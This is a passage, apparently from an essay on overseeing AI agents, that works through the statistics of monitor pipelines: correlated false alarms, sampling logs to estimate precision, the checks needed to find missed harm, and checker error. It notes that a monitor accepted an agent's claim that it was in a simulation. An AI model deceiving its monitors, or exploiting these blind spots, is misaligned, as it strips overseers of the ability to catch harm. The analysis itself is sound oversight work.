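$$\frac{0.90\,(0.1+0.9\times0.90)}{0.05\,(0.1+0.9\times0.05)}\approx 113$$

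and the chance of harm is 53%. Copying on half of the logs lowers it to 25%. A computer that assumes independence would report 76.6% in all three cases.

Berger and colleagues' rule doesn't require anyone to enter these numbers, but its success still depends on them. Somebody has to know that the people perform well above chance, that the AI system is usually right, and that they don't make all the same mistakes. The rule also gives a verdict rather than the chance of harm, which an overseer needs to decide whether stopping an agent is worth the disruption.

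Fischer and colleagues found in 1978 that nobody could tell whether decision aids had improved real decisions, or by how much. Busy organisations rarely agree to run experiments, important decisions are often unique, and a good decision can still turn out badly. AI monitoring has one advantage here because the same pipeline handles thousands of similar cases. Edwards preferred counts to human estimates wherever counts were available, and people can get them by checking a sample of logs.

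### What a sample of checks can estimate

The easiest useful check is to compare a sample of the final reports with the original logs. Suppose the overseer sees only the reviewer's "harmful" reports, which are correct 5.6% of the time in the running example. If someone checks 100 of them at random and six are correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 12%. This range is wide, but it excludes 15.4%, the probability of harm that the monitor's flag alone would justify. The check requires no model of the chain because it covers every stage at once. The estimate holds only while the pipeline and the mix of cases stay the same.

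A sample of flags can also reveal dependence between two monitors. Of 100 flags from the first monitor, about 85 will be false alarms. An independent second monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about four of those 85 logs, while one that copies the first monitor a tenth of the time would flag about twelve. Shared false alarms cause most of the problem in the calculation above, so this test is worth the effort.

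Missed harm is much harder to measure. If a share q of cleared logs is harmful, the number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}\approx\frac{3}{q}$$

In the running example, q is about 0.1%, so n is about 2,800. Reviewing that many logs at five minutes each would take nearly six weeks of full-time work and may find only one miss.

One miss is not enough to estimate a hit rate. About 9,400 checks would find ten misses on average. Even with ten misses, if we treat the count of 90 caught cases as exact, the hit rate could plausibly be from 83% to 95%. If the base rate were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, finding a single miss would take about 285,000 checks, or twelve years of one person's work.

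The checkers make errors too. If they wrongly call 1% of harmless logs harmful, 2,800 checks of cleared logs would produce about 28 false reports of missed harm and about three correct ones, so each report needs a second reading. Checkers can also mistake harmful logs for harmless ones, which is harder to correct. Participants in one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies accepted nearly half of an agent's wrong answers with the full record in front of them. If checkers overlook the same harm that the monitor missed, the measured hit rate will be too high.

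Checking the most suspicious cleared logs more often can save a lot of work. If the monitor gives each log a score, and five of the ten missed cases are among the highest-scoring 5% of cleared logs, about 280 checks there would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The other five would be as hard to find as before. These would include any cases where the monitor was confidently wrong, as when one of Anthropic's monitors accepted an agent's claim that it was working in a simulation.
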